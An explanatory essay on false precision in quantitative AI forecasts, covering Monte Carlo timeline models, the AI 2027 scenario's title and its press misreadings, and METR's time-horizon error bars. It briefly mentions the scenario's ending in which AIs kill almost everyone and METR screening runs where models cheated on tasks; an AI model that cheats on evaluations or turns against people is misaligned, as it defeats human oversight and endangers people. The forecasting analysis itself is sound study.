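# False precision and the communication of quantitative AI forecasts

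## What an AI forecast contains and how it can look more exact than it is

AI forecasts estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, or how likely they are to cause a given harm. They come from surveys of researchers, prediction markets, computer models and simple extrapolation of trends, and they differ widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND drafted mostly by language models, compares several of them. In early 2026, the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people) on the forecasting site Metaculus was about 2033. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

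A single figure such as 2033 leaves out most of the forecast, which usually includes a range of possible dates, some of them decades apart, and judgements about how far to trust the method. False precision means stating or showing a result more exactly than the inputs and the model justify. This is easy to do with AI forecasts because a computer will return as many digits as requested, however rough the inputs are.

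### A date as a distribution

A forecaster who does not know when a milestone will arrive can still say how likely each year is. A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome. Its median is the date by which the event is 50% likely to have happened, and its mode is the single most likely year. For AI milestones, the median is usually later than the mode, because the event cannot happen before today but could happen very late, which gives the distribution a long tail to the right. For example, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had 2027 as their mode in *AI 2027* and somewhat later medians.

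A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. The 10% and 90% quantiles bound an 80% interval, a range that should contain the outcome four times in five. In August 2026, three members of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, each gave these quantiles for a milestone they call Automated Coder. It is reached when the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasts, published in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

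| Forecaster | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three colleagues share a model and nearly agree about how soon the milestone could come, with 10% quantiles within five months of each other. Their 90% quantiles, which show how late it could come, span forty years. Someone who heard only Lifland's median of January 2030 would be unlikely to guess that Lifland also put a 10% chance on a date after October 2070.

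Estimates of quantities that already have a true value also come with intervals. *Training compute of frontier AI models*, by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, estimated that training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) grew 4.1-fold a year for notable models from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Using only the data since February 2022, the estimate was 4.4, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8. Without the intervals, readers could not tell that the second estimate is much less certain than the first.

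### How a model turns guesses into a date

Many timeline models use a quantity called effective compute. Developers can improve an AI system by training it with more computation, or by finding better algorithms and data that make the same computation go further. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by that gain in efficiency. The modeller estimates how much of it a milestone needs and how fast the supply is growing, then calculates when supply will meet that need. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, an older example, combines compute requirements with algorithmic progress, investment and hardware cost to give a probability for each year.

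Since nobody knows these inputs exactly, modellers use Monte Carlo simulation. The program draws a random value for each uncertain input from the distribution the forecaster has given it, calculates the resulting date, and repeats this thousands of times. The modeller then reads the median and other quantiles from the distribution of those dates.

Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster multiplies five inputs to estimate the gap between the effective compute of the largest training run to date and the amount some milestone needs. For each input, the forecaster has a central value and is 90% confident that the true value lies between a third of it and three times it. The inputs are independent, so knowing the error in one gives no information about the errors in the others. They are also lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow the bell-shaped normal curve, so an estimate three times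 too high is as likely as one three times too low.

Multiplying the inputs means adding their logarithms. When independent errors add, the spread grows with the square root of their number, so the logarithm of the product has √5, or about 2.24, times the spread of a single input. The factor of 3 becomes

3^√5 ≈ 11.7,

and the forecaster knows the gap only to within a factor of about 12 either way. (It is not 3⁵ = 243, because some errors will cancel.)

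The effect of this uncertainty on the date depends on how fast effective compute grows. At fourfold growth a year, it takes ln 11.7 / ln 4, or about 1.8 years, to grow by a factor of 11.7. If the central estimate of the gap is 360, fourfold growth closes it in four and a quarter years, in March 2031, with a 90% interval from about the middle of 2029 to the end of 2032. If effective compute only doubles each year, growing by the same factor takes 3.5 years, so a forecast with a median of March 2031 would have an interval from the summer of 2027 to the autumn of 2034.

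A reader who sees only "March 2031" does not learn that the inputs leave an uncertainty of 1.8 years either way, and running the simulation more times does not reduce that uncertainty. With fourfold growth, the median of 10,000 runs will normally lie within ten days of the value that endless runs would give, and a million runs bring it within a day. The month is therefore sound as a statement about the simulation.

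A factor of three is not an especially pessimistic assumption. Epoch AI's piece on software progress gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, a factor of five either way, and its author declines to name one exact rate with confidence. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut one input from three years to one within a single quarter. That input was the length of coding task, in human working time, that an AI must complete 80% of the time to count as an Automated Coder.

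The growth rates in the example are slow by current figures, which makes the spread in years look larger than it might be. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Combined with tenfold annual software progress, that would make effective compute grow fiftyfold a year, and a factor of 12 would correspond to less than eight months of growth. But the growth rate then becomes the main unknown. If software progress is anywhere from twofold to fiftyfold a year, a millionfold gap takes between two and a half and six years to close.

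The example also assumes that the errors are independent, which favors the forecaster. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published Bio Anchors, a much-cited model with a median around 2050. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains how it missed. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a later version, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch's figures put the growth at 10.7-fold. Most of the difference came from algorithmic progress, which they had expected to be 30% a year but was about threefold, and the smaller errors were all in the same direction. Updating Davidson's version with the newer figures moved its median from 2043 to 2030.

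### What the model calculates and what the forecaster believes

A simulation's model output is what follows from its inputs if the model is right. An all-things-considered forecast is what the forecasters believe after weighing that output against other evidence and the model's faults. The two can be years apart. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) says that only some of its parameters rest on data and calls the rest "intuitive guesses". Lifland's median moved from late 2030 in the model output to mid-2032 all things considered, mainly because of unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He also moved the 90% quantile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept the median the same and widened the distribution in both directions.

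Widening now looks like the better of the two corrections. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, to calculate that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model-based distribution had given a speed-up that large by November a probability of under 4%. The group's members now all expect the Superhuman AI Researcher, the milestone at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The forecasts clearly needed an allowance for the model being wrong, but it was much harder to say in advance which direction it should take.

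### Precision, accuracy and two sorts of uncertainty

Precision is how specific a statement is, and accuracy is how close it comes to the truth. A forecast of "14 March 2031" is precise, but it is inaccurate if the milestone arrives in 2028. "Some time before 2060" would then be accurate but too vague to be much use. A single date can be checked against one event, but checking a distribution takes many events. About one in ten of the things a forecaster calls 10% likely should happen. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasting lacks the resolved forecasts needed for this check.

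A distribution can be wide because of chance in the world or ignorance about it. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) illustrates chance with a mathematical model of AI that improves itself. If progress is smooth, growth in the model runs away after 16.65 months. If progress comes as separate ideas, the time varies even when every parameter is known, so studying the parameters cannot remove the spread. The spread is slight when there are many small ideas but wide when there are only a few large ones. With lumpy progress, the model gives a 14–20% chance that growth runs away within the first year.

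The range of 2 to 50 for software progress mostly reflects ignorance rather than chance. There is some true rate, and better data would narrow the range. Monte Carlo simulation combines chance and ignorance into one curve, and a reader cannot separate them by looking at it. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to wait for more research, and it affects how far the estimate is likely to move with new evidence (its resilience).

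### Four ways of overstating certainty

The most visible form of false precision is too many digits. The August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project came with a three-input calculator. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present speed-up in coding from AI of 2x, a speed-up of 20x at the Automated Coder milestone, and a doubling time of five months for the speed-up minus one. That quantity must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and the calculator prints "May 2028". The evidence for the first input included a METR study that found 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR itself thought too low, and a survey of staff at the AI company Anthropic that averaged 4x. Changing that input to 1.2x moves the date to May 2029, while 4x moves it to autumn 2027. The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are too uncertain for the month to be informative. Similarly, the self-improvement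 model's 16.65 months is harmless as the result of a calculation, but becomes falsely precise if someone adds it to today's date to make a forecast.

Even a short headline number can mislead. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) breaks the arrival of AGI into a series of necessary steps, gives each a probability between 16% and 95%, and multiplies them to get 0.4%. That single significant digit is still more than this method can support. In a chain of ten steps, lowering every probability by a fifth cuts the product to about a ninth of its value. The title's "<1%" is sounder because it gives only an upper bound.

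Charts can overstate certainty even without numbers. A Monte Carlo program produces a smooth curve because it samples many times from smooth input distributions, and the curve would be just as smooth if every input were a guess. Sliders and shaded bands help readers consider other values, but a chart's polish is not evidence of the quality of the estimates behind it.

A forecast may also give no indication of whether the model itself is right. A 90% interval from a simulation covers only the uncertainty that the modeller put in. Bio Anchors gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the current median. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, thought it was overconfident because it used single values for key inputs when it should have used distributions. According to the RAND review, nobody had systematically and independently replicated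 Cotra's or Davidson's model, and modest changes to the biological estimates could shift the dates in Bio Anchors by decades. This is probably the most serious of the four problems, because readers can discount surplus digits or ask for a missing range, but they can't see a faulty assumption in the output.

How well a forecast is communicated does not determine whether it will come true. In January 2026 Cotra took some care in forecasting the length of software task that the best AI would complete half the time by the end of the year, giving a median of 24 hours, a 20% quantile of about 15 and an 80% quantile of about 40. Cotra (2026) admits in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early March the forecast already looked much too low. A badly communicated forecast can also prove right. Many people took the year in the title of *AI 2027* for a confident prediction, which the group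 behind it had never made, and by November 2026 those still updating the group's forecasts thought 2027 was the likely year for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

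## How the year in the title of AI 2027 was read

*AI 2027* is a story about the near future that is also meant as a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, published it with four co-authors in April 2025. In the story, AI systems that write code speed up AI research at a fictional American company. During 2027 the research becomes self-sustaining, which *AI 2027* calls an intelligence explosion. Within about a year, it leads from automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every mental task. The story has two endings. In the one Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought more likely, the company keeps racing and its AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, it slows down for a few months and makes its AIs safe.

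The title gives a year but doesn't specify an event or its probability. Readers filled in both, often incorrectly. The case is unusually well documented because the authors later published a history of their forecasts and a list of the mistakes they had found in the press.

### Why the scenario kept its year

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 from December 2022 until February 2025, when he moved it to 2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The team finished a draft of the scenario before that change, in December 2024, and published it two months after the change with 2027 still in the title. Eli Lifland, who did much of the work on the scenario's timelines, had a median of 2031.

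The year was still defensible as a mode, since Kokotajlo thought 2027 the single most likely year and, by Lifland's account, the rest of the team thought it the most likely or close to it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, gave this as the reason for keeping the year and added that "it would be annoying to change". Lifland said in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the team could put new estimates of computing power into the finished text without upsetting the plot, but would have had to rewrite a great deal to move the intelligence explosion to 2028 or 2029.

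Kokotajlo saw AI 2027 as a sequel to his 2021 blog post "What 2026 Looks Like", which had held up well. He liked "What 2027 Looks Like" until discussions persuaded him that the title should be short and include the number. Another candidate, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", became an unofficial subtitle.

Anyone who read past the title could find plenty of doubt. In the foreword, Kokotajlo and colleagues called the scenario their "best guess" but also "one of many possible futures", and said that predicting the course of superhuman AI was impossible. They added in a footnote that their medians were somewhat later than 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland announced the scenario online with the words "We are highly uncertain, of course". Alexander was the most forthcoming, subtitling his introduction "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He gave Kokotajlo's median as 2028 and said that his own and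 the other members' medians were later still.

Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means roughly a one in five chance that events move at least that quickly. That is hard to reconcile with "best guess" unless the reader knows that the most likely single year can come well before the median. He also referred to "our 3-5 year timeline", which runs from 2028 to 2030 if counted from April 2025 and so excludes 2027.

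AI 2027 separated the year from its uncertainty before any reader did. Its title gives the mode, the single most likely year, while the medians appeared in a footnote and a blog post, so people who heard only the title couldn't tell that there were other numbers.

### Which parts of the story were forecasts

AI 2027 is a detailed story, and each detail makes it less likely to come true as written. Lifland told AXRP that the team had aimed to be as plausible as possible at the level of detail it wanted. A concrete story gives other people something definite to dispute. It also feels more real than an abstract argument, and people are more likely to read it to the end. But telling one meant including some details that the team thought improbable. For example, the team had to give the AIs a specific goal, and Lifland recalled putting the probability of the one it chose at perhaps 10% or 20%.

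Choosing the likeliest event at every step does not solve the problem. Lifland's example was a 3% chance each month of something very strange. In any one month the best guess is that nothing strange happens, so an author who follows the best guess every month will write a story with no strange events in it. But over two years the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 52%,

and over five years it is about 84%. A plot made entirely of likely months is an unlikely plot. Lifland thought the team had probably included too few surprises, though he saw that each one would have given critics something to point at.

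The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, read the text as a series of dated claims and judged each passage less likely than the last to come true by its stated time. He doubted, for instance, that a company would have a model "great" at helping with AI research by late 2025. He is right that the odds fall with each passage, and Lifland would probably not dispute it. They disagree about whether this counts against the scenario. Falling odds would discredit the text as a prediction, but they are unavoidable if it is one sample from many possible futures.

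Lifland distinguished the scenario's details from a few high-level matters, including the timeline, where the team tried to write down what it thought most likely. The year in the title was therefore meant as a forecast in a way that details such as the AIs' particular goals were not. The title does not mark that difference, so a reader who decided, as Marcus did, that the whole scenario was fiction had as much excuse as one who took every date literally.

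Lifland said the team wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single ending would make people think they were more confident than they were. They took no similar precaution with the date, and both endings branch from the same version of 2027.

US vice-president JD Vance "appeared to reference" AI 2027 in a May 2025 interview when discussing the AI arms race with China, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. That arms race is a large part of the scenario's plot. The newspaper did not report that Vance was planning for 2027 or that the scenario had changed any policy.

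### How a longer forecast became a delayed doomsday

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. He said the group's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now a bit longer still. His usual answer had become "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". On 22 November Kokotajlo and colleagues added a paragraph to the foreword saying that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their modal year, and that their medians had been "somewhat longer".

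Some readers had already been judging later forecasts against the year in the title. One, quoted by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, complained that the team had added a delay each time it discussed its timelines after publication, going from 2027 to 2028, then 2029, then 2030. Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 when the scenario came out, and this reader had evidently taken the title for the opening forecast. The rest of the complaint was fair. The median had moved by about two years in seven months, and it is reasonable to ask how much a forecast is worth if a few months of news can change it that much. Another reader thought that a shift of a few years did not change the message at all.

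At the end of December the group released a new forecasting model, and the press reported a postponement. In its correction, the group named four articles, whose headlines appear below beside what the group had said.

| Outlet | Headline | What the authors had stated |
|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity" | Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026 |
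| Inc | "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", followed by news of a change of mind | 2027 was the most likely year for AGI. Humanity dies in 2030, in one of the two endings |
| The Independent | "AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'", followed by a reference to a "doom timeline" | Medians for AGI of December 2030 (Kokotajlo) and January 2035 (Lifland) |
| Daily Mirror | A promise to reveal "exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity" | They could not "confidently predict a specific year" |

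Inc's headline put the end of humanity in 2027, the only year in the title and three years earlier than in the scenario. The Guardian's verb is also odd, since a forecaster who revises an estimate has not delayed anything. eWeek's headline, *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, similarly treated the revision as good news. If only the estimate had changed, nobody had gained any time, though the headline had some basis because part of the revision came from slower progress than the scenario had shown. The eWeek article did tell readers that Kokotajlo had always presented the scenario as one possible future and not a prophecy.

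The Irish Examiner's article kept about half of the forecast's uncertainty, but its headline, which was the Guardian's minus the first word, kept none. The article said that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. It then reported that the authors now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027", as though the two dates were the same kind of number. It quoted Kokotajlo's November post, including the sentence about timelines having been longer than 2027 all along, but stopped just before "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". It also said that the new forecast had no date for the destruction of humanity, which was the subject of the headline.

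AI Futures Project sorted the mistakes into three kinds. The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that the authors were once confident of 2027. The foreword, the footnote and Alexander's introduction clearly support the authors on this point.

The second mistake was to compare the old mode with a new figure closer to a median, which made the forecast appear to have moved further than it had. The group found this mistake in the Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post. It accepted some of the blame, calling the comparison "wrong, but tricky" because it had not shown its old medians or its new mode prominently. Readers of the paragraph added to the foreword in November could learn that the medians had been longer but not by how much, so a reporter who wanted a like-for-like comparison had to find the old figure elsewhere.

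The same four newspapers made the third mistake, mistaking one author's numbers for another's. The website for the new model opened with Lifland's parameters, and a note at the top left of the page identified them as his, but the articles presented the resulting dates as Kokotajlo's view. After the articles appeared, the group changed the default to Kokotajlo's parameters.

The display would have misled readers even as a report of Lifland's opinion, because it showed the model's output and not his all-things-considered forecast. His median for AGI was about a year and a half earlier than the model's. A newspaper that copied the default dates was therefore reporting a calculation that neither man fully believed.

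Together, these mistakes made the forecast seem to have slipped further than it had. The Irish Examiner gave 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence, apparently from that default display. A reader who subtracted the year in the title would conclude that the forecast had slipped by seven years. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved back by about two and a half years since April 2025, and Lifland's by about three and a half. Superintelligence should come somewhat later than AGI, but that explains only part of the gap, because the original scenario had superintelligence arriving by early 2028.

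Comparing the old mode with a new mode would have been more consistent but not very informative. In 2026 a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog pointed out that Kokotajlo's modal year had moved from 2027 to 2028. In the same update, his probability that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything by the end of 2027 fell from 25% to 23%. Journalists comparing the modes would have reported a one-year delay, even though this probability had barely changed.

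### Whether a range would have made a better title

A title such as "AI 2027–2047" would have made it clear that the authors did not know the year. It would also have made later revisions less embarrassing, since a median could move from 2028 to 2030 and stay inside the range. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long objected to people trading AI timelines, thought the actual title gave up credibility after 2027 arrived in exchange for attention before then, and that more cooperative people would suffer for it. The authors answered that they would probably have changed it if he had complained before publication. One of them had come to think that only "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better, among the titles on their shortlist.

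Others defended the title, arguing that a vaguer one might have drawn far fewer readers and that the year sums up the story, which spends only a few paragraphs on what superintelligence would be like. People who expect AI this soon arguably ought to say so loudly, so that others can prepare, or hold them to it if they are wrong. A more practical defence was that few people will object to the title if AI has plainly become extraordinary by the end of 2027, and that if it has not, calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have prevented the criticism.

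Without a stated probability, a reader cannot tell whether the range 2027–2047 is meant to have a 50% or a 90% chance of containing the event. Someone who took the midpoint would arrive at 2037, six years after even Lifland's median at publication. Headline writers could still shorten the range to "as soon as 2027". The range would also suit the forecast better than it would suit the story, because the story's events have to happen on particular dates.

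A different title would not have prevented every mistake in January 2026. The mix-up between Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, came from a website's default setting. Printing the medians as numbers right beside the year would have been easier and probably the best remedy. Alexander's subtitle came close to that in five words, but it was on his blog and not on the scenario.

The history of one document can't show how much any of this would have helped. Nobody published the same scenario under a different title, so there is no comparison for the misreadings or the attention it received. The known press errors come from articles that AI 2027's authors singled out because they were wrong, so they don't show how often journalists got it right. The headlines also don't show what readers came to believe. Finding that out would require an experiment that randomly assigns people to see the same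 forecast in different forms.

### The headline of November 2026

On 10 November 2026 the group published an update in which its members moved their forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to 2027. This time the group itself, rather than a newspaper, wrote the headline: "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

The post's forecast was less certain than its title suggested. Lifland and colleagues began by warning that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They called it likely that SAR would arrive in 2027, but no stronger than that. They gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which can automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. At the low end of that range, TED-AI would probably not arrive by the end of 2027.

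The group's methods gave slightly different years for SAR. An extrapolation from what staff report about AI's help with their work gave mid-2028, and several other simple extrapolations gave the second half of 2027. The group's main model, restricted to runs that matched METR's new estimate of the pace of AI progress, had a median of February 2027.

The title kept one hedge, "Looks Like", and dropped the others. The most serious omission was the condition that nobody deliberately slows AI down. In the same post, the group argued that it was "incredibly urgent" to pause or pace development. Anyone who saw only the title would learn that the explosion was coming, but not that the group wanted people to prevent it. The words "After All" were also somewhat misleading. They suggest that the group had once predicted 2027, abandoned that prediction and then returned to it, which is very close to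 the story it had spent January correcting.

Two headlines about the update were more cautious than the authors' own. One was on *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), carried by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (Ifeng) on 12 November, which says that the superhuman AI researcher "may" come next year. The article kept the assumption of no slowdown, gave METR's range of uncertainty, and noted that one of METR's key figures was a guess.

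The summary line above the article wrongly said that the forecast date for SAR had moved forward by five months. The five months came from a separate calculation, in which the authors found that, if METR was right, AI's acceleration of research was running five months ahead of the pace in the original scenario. Their forecast for SAR had moved much further. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so a date in 2027 brought even his median forward by about a year or more. The article itself reported both facts correctly.

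A week later Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported for the American defence site Defense One that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", in the words of the headline. "May" and "as soon as" convey the uncertainty, and either would have improved the title *AI 2027*. But they give only the early end of the forecast range. The headline would be equally true if the chance were 5% or 60%, and a military planner would presumably want to know which. The headline also referred to superintelligence, whereas the group's firmest prediction was for the narrower SAR.

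Some people seemed to treat the year as settled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that others were treating full superintelligence that year as the baseline when it was only a possibility. He thought the update was in the right direction, and that giving superintelligence in 2027 no real chance was a clear mistake. He advised distrusting both plans that need time beyond 2027 and plans that have no fallback if the crucial events come later.

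## How METR's measurements became single figures

The report that moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts to 2027 came from METR, whose chart of time horizons had been widely used in AI forecasting since March 2025. METR gave wide ranges with both the chart and the report, but many people who repeated its results gave only the central estimate.

### From human hours to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. To find out how long tasks take people, METR pays skilled professionals to do them as quickly as they can. It has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page with the current chart,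 a task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. Some tasks have no reliable human time, so METR uses an expert's estimate or the times from its own quality tests.

The AI model then attempts each task six times. METR's staff look for runs in which it cheated, and fit a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The curve can be written as

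p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length for a human, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The 80% horizon, which METR also publishes, comes from the same two numbers and equals h divided by 4^(1/b). With b = 1, a model with a four-hour time horizon has an 80% horizon of one hour. This has an odd consequence. A model that improves only on very hard tasks gets a flatter curve, and its 80% horizon can go down.

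Real results are less smooth than the curve. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR calculates the error bars by bootstrapping. A program draws a new set of tasks at random from the original set, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and fits the curve again. It repeats this many times, and the error bars span the middle 95% of the results. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that METR added to the chart in December 2025, the central estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes and the interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper bound is about eleven times the lower bound, a difference of three and a half doublings, or about two years of progress at the long-run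 rate of one doubling every six to seven months.

Even this interval covers only the uncertainty due to the selection of tasks. It doesn't account for METR's choice of conventions or for other kinds of work. For example, METR uses the geometric mean, and the arithmetic mean would make the average task about 25% longer. When METR applied the method to tasks that require seeing and using a computer screen, the time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

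### The slope and the score

In January 2026 one of the paper's main authors wrote a note for METR about people reading too much into the chart. The author had "no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true time horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and saw little reason to care whether a new model's was 10% or 20% longer than the last model's. An AI with a four-hour time horizon usually finishes tasks much faster than a person would, so the figure does not mean that it can work alone for four hours. It also does not mean that people can hand over every shorter task, because some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

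The author still defended the slope of the trend. Models' time horizons range from about a second to many hours, so even a large error in one of them barely changes the slope. If GPT-2, from February 2019, had a time horizon of one second, a line from there to the bottom of the Opus 4.5 interval implies a doubling every 6.4 months, and a line to the top implies a doubling every 5.0 months. An elevenfold uncertainty in Opus 4.5's time horizon therefore changes the estimated pace by about a quarter. The recent part of the slope is less certain because most of the longer tasks have no human timings. A colleague of the author's pointed out that a consistent error in estimating the length of these tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

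A forecast needs both a starting time horizon and a doubling time. If the central figure for Opus 4.5 doubles every seven months, the time horizon reaches 167 hours, a month of human work, in November 2028. Starting from the upper end of the interval moves that date to late summer 2027, and starting from the lower end moves it to late summer 2029. If the central figure doubles every three and a half months instead, the date is May 2027. The note's author also warned that the AI Futures Project's model is very sensitive to how much the trend speeds up. Changing that parameter alone can move the forecast date of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

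The following month, *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI* (Huckins, 2026), in MIT Technology Review, reported that Opus 4.5 might manage tasks of about five hours, but that the real figure could be anywhere from two to 20 hours. Sydney Von Arx of METR's technical staff told Huckins that there were "a bunch of ways that people are reading too much into the graph". The writer Derek Thompson quoted this remark when introducing a list of myths about the graph. By April, people were drawing conclusions from it about things METR had not measured. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), optimists were using it to show that AGI was close, people worried about safety were using it to show that catastrophe was close, and chief executives were changing strategy because AI might replace whole departments.

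Some of the misreadings were about the measure itself. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that AI was "getting twice as good" every seven months or so, though the doubling was in task length. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a reference page by specialists, describes a model's score as the longest task it can complete, but then explains the logistic method correctly. Published doubling times also differed. A post called *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* discussed a doubling time of three and a half months, and in November Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributed a doubling every four months to the original plot. Much of the difference comes from the choice of period, since progress sped up in about 2024, but a doubling time given alone doesn't show which period it covers.

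### When models outgrew the tasks

In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The new figures generally fell inside the old intervals (METR, 2026), which is mildly reassuring, though the two sets shared many tasks and so were not independent tests. But in May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart with a notice that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". Five months earlier, the interval for Opus 4.5 had already extended above 16 hours.

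The notice communicates well because it gives a definite point beyond which readers should stop trusting the numbers. The page is less careful in its chart of how one model's success falls with task length, which shows the fitted curve without a bootstrapped interval, so readers see a single line crossing 50% at one point.

On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR had included much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Results like these are hard to place on a single curve measured in hours, and readers would not have learned of these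 weaknesses from a longer time horizon alone.

A day later, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), by the writer Ramez Naam, used company data to attack extrapolations from the chart. Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR's units to estimate what the frontier's 80% horizon would have been on 1 September. The result, 26.7 hours, was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies company figures of about 12 and 9 minutes. The 26.7 hours is a reconstruction, not a METR measurement, and it uses the less secure 80% horizon, but no plausible error in the conversion would explain a gap that large. The gap more likely arises because messy work inside a company differs greatly from METR's self-contained tasks, as METR had warned. Error bars calculated from one set of tasks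 do not measure how well the result applies to another.

### From "about twice" to "5 months ahead"

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index to compare its models' progress since October 2025 with their progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other versions of the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, which lies outside the interval because the interval only accounts for noise within one analysis, not the choice of analysis.

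METR's overall judgement was "around twice" the historical rate on well-specified tasks, and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the range of 1.3 to 3 is wide enough. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

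In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had an AI model redraw METR's chart without its trend lines, out of concern that the lines framed the data too strongly. dprkay thought the points looked like a jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) kept METR's range of 1.3 to 3 but labelled it "CI", for confidence interval. The label makes METR's judgement look like a statistical result, although METR's phrase "would not be surprised" has no stated probability.

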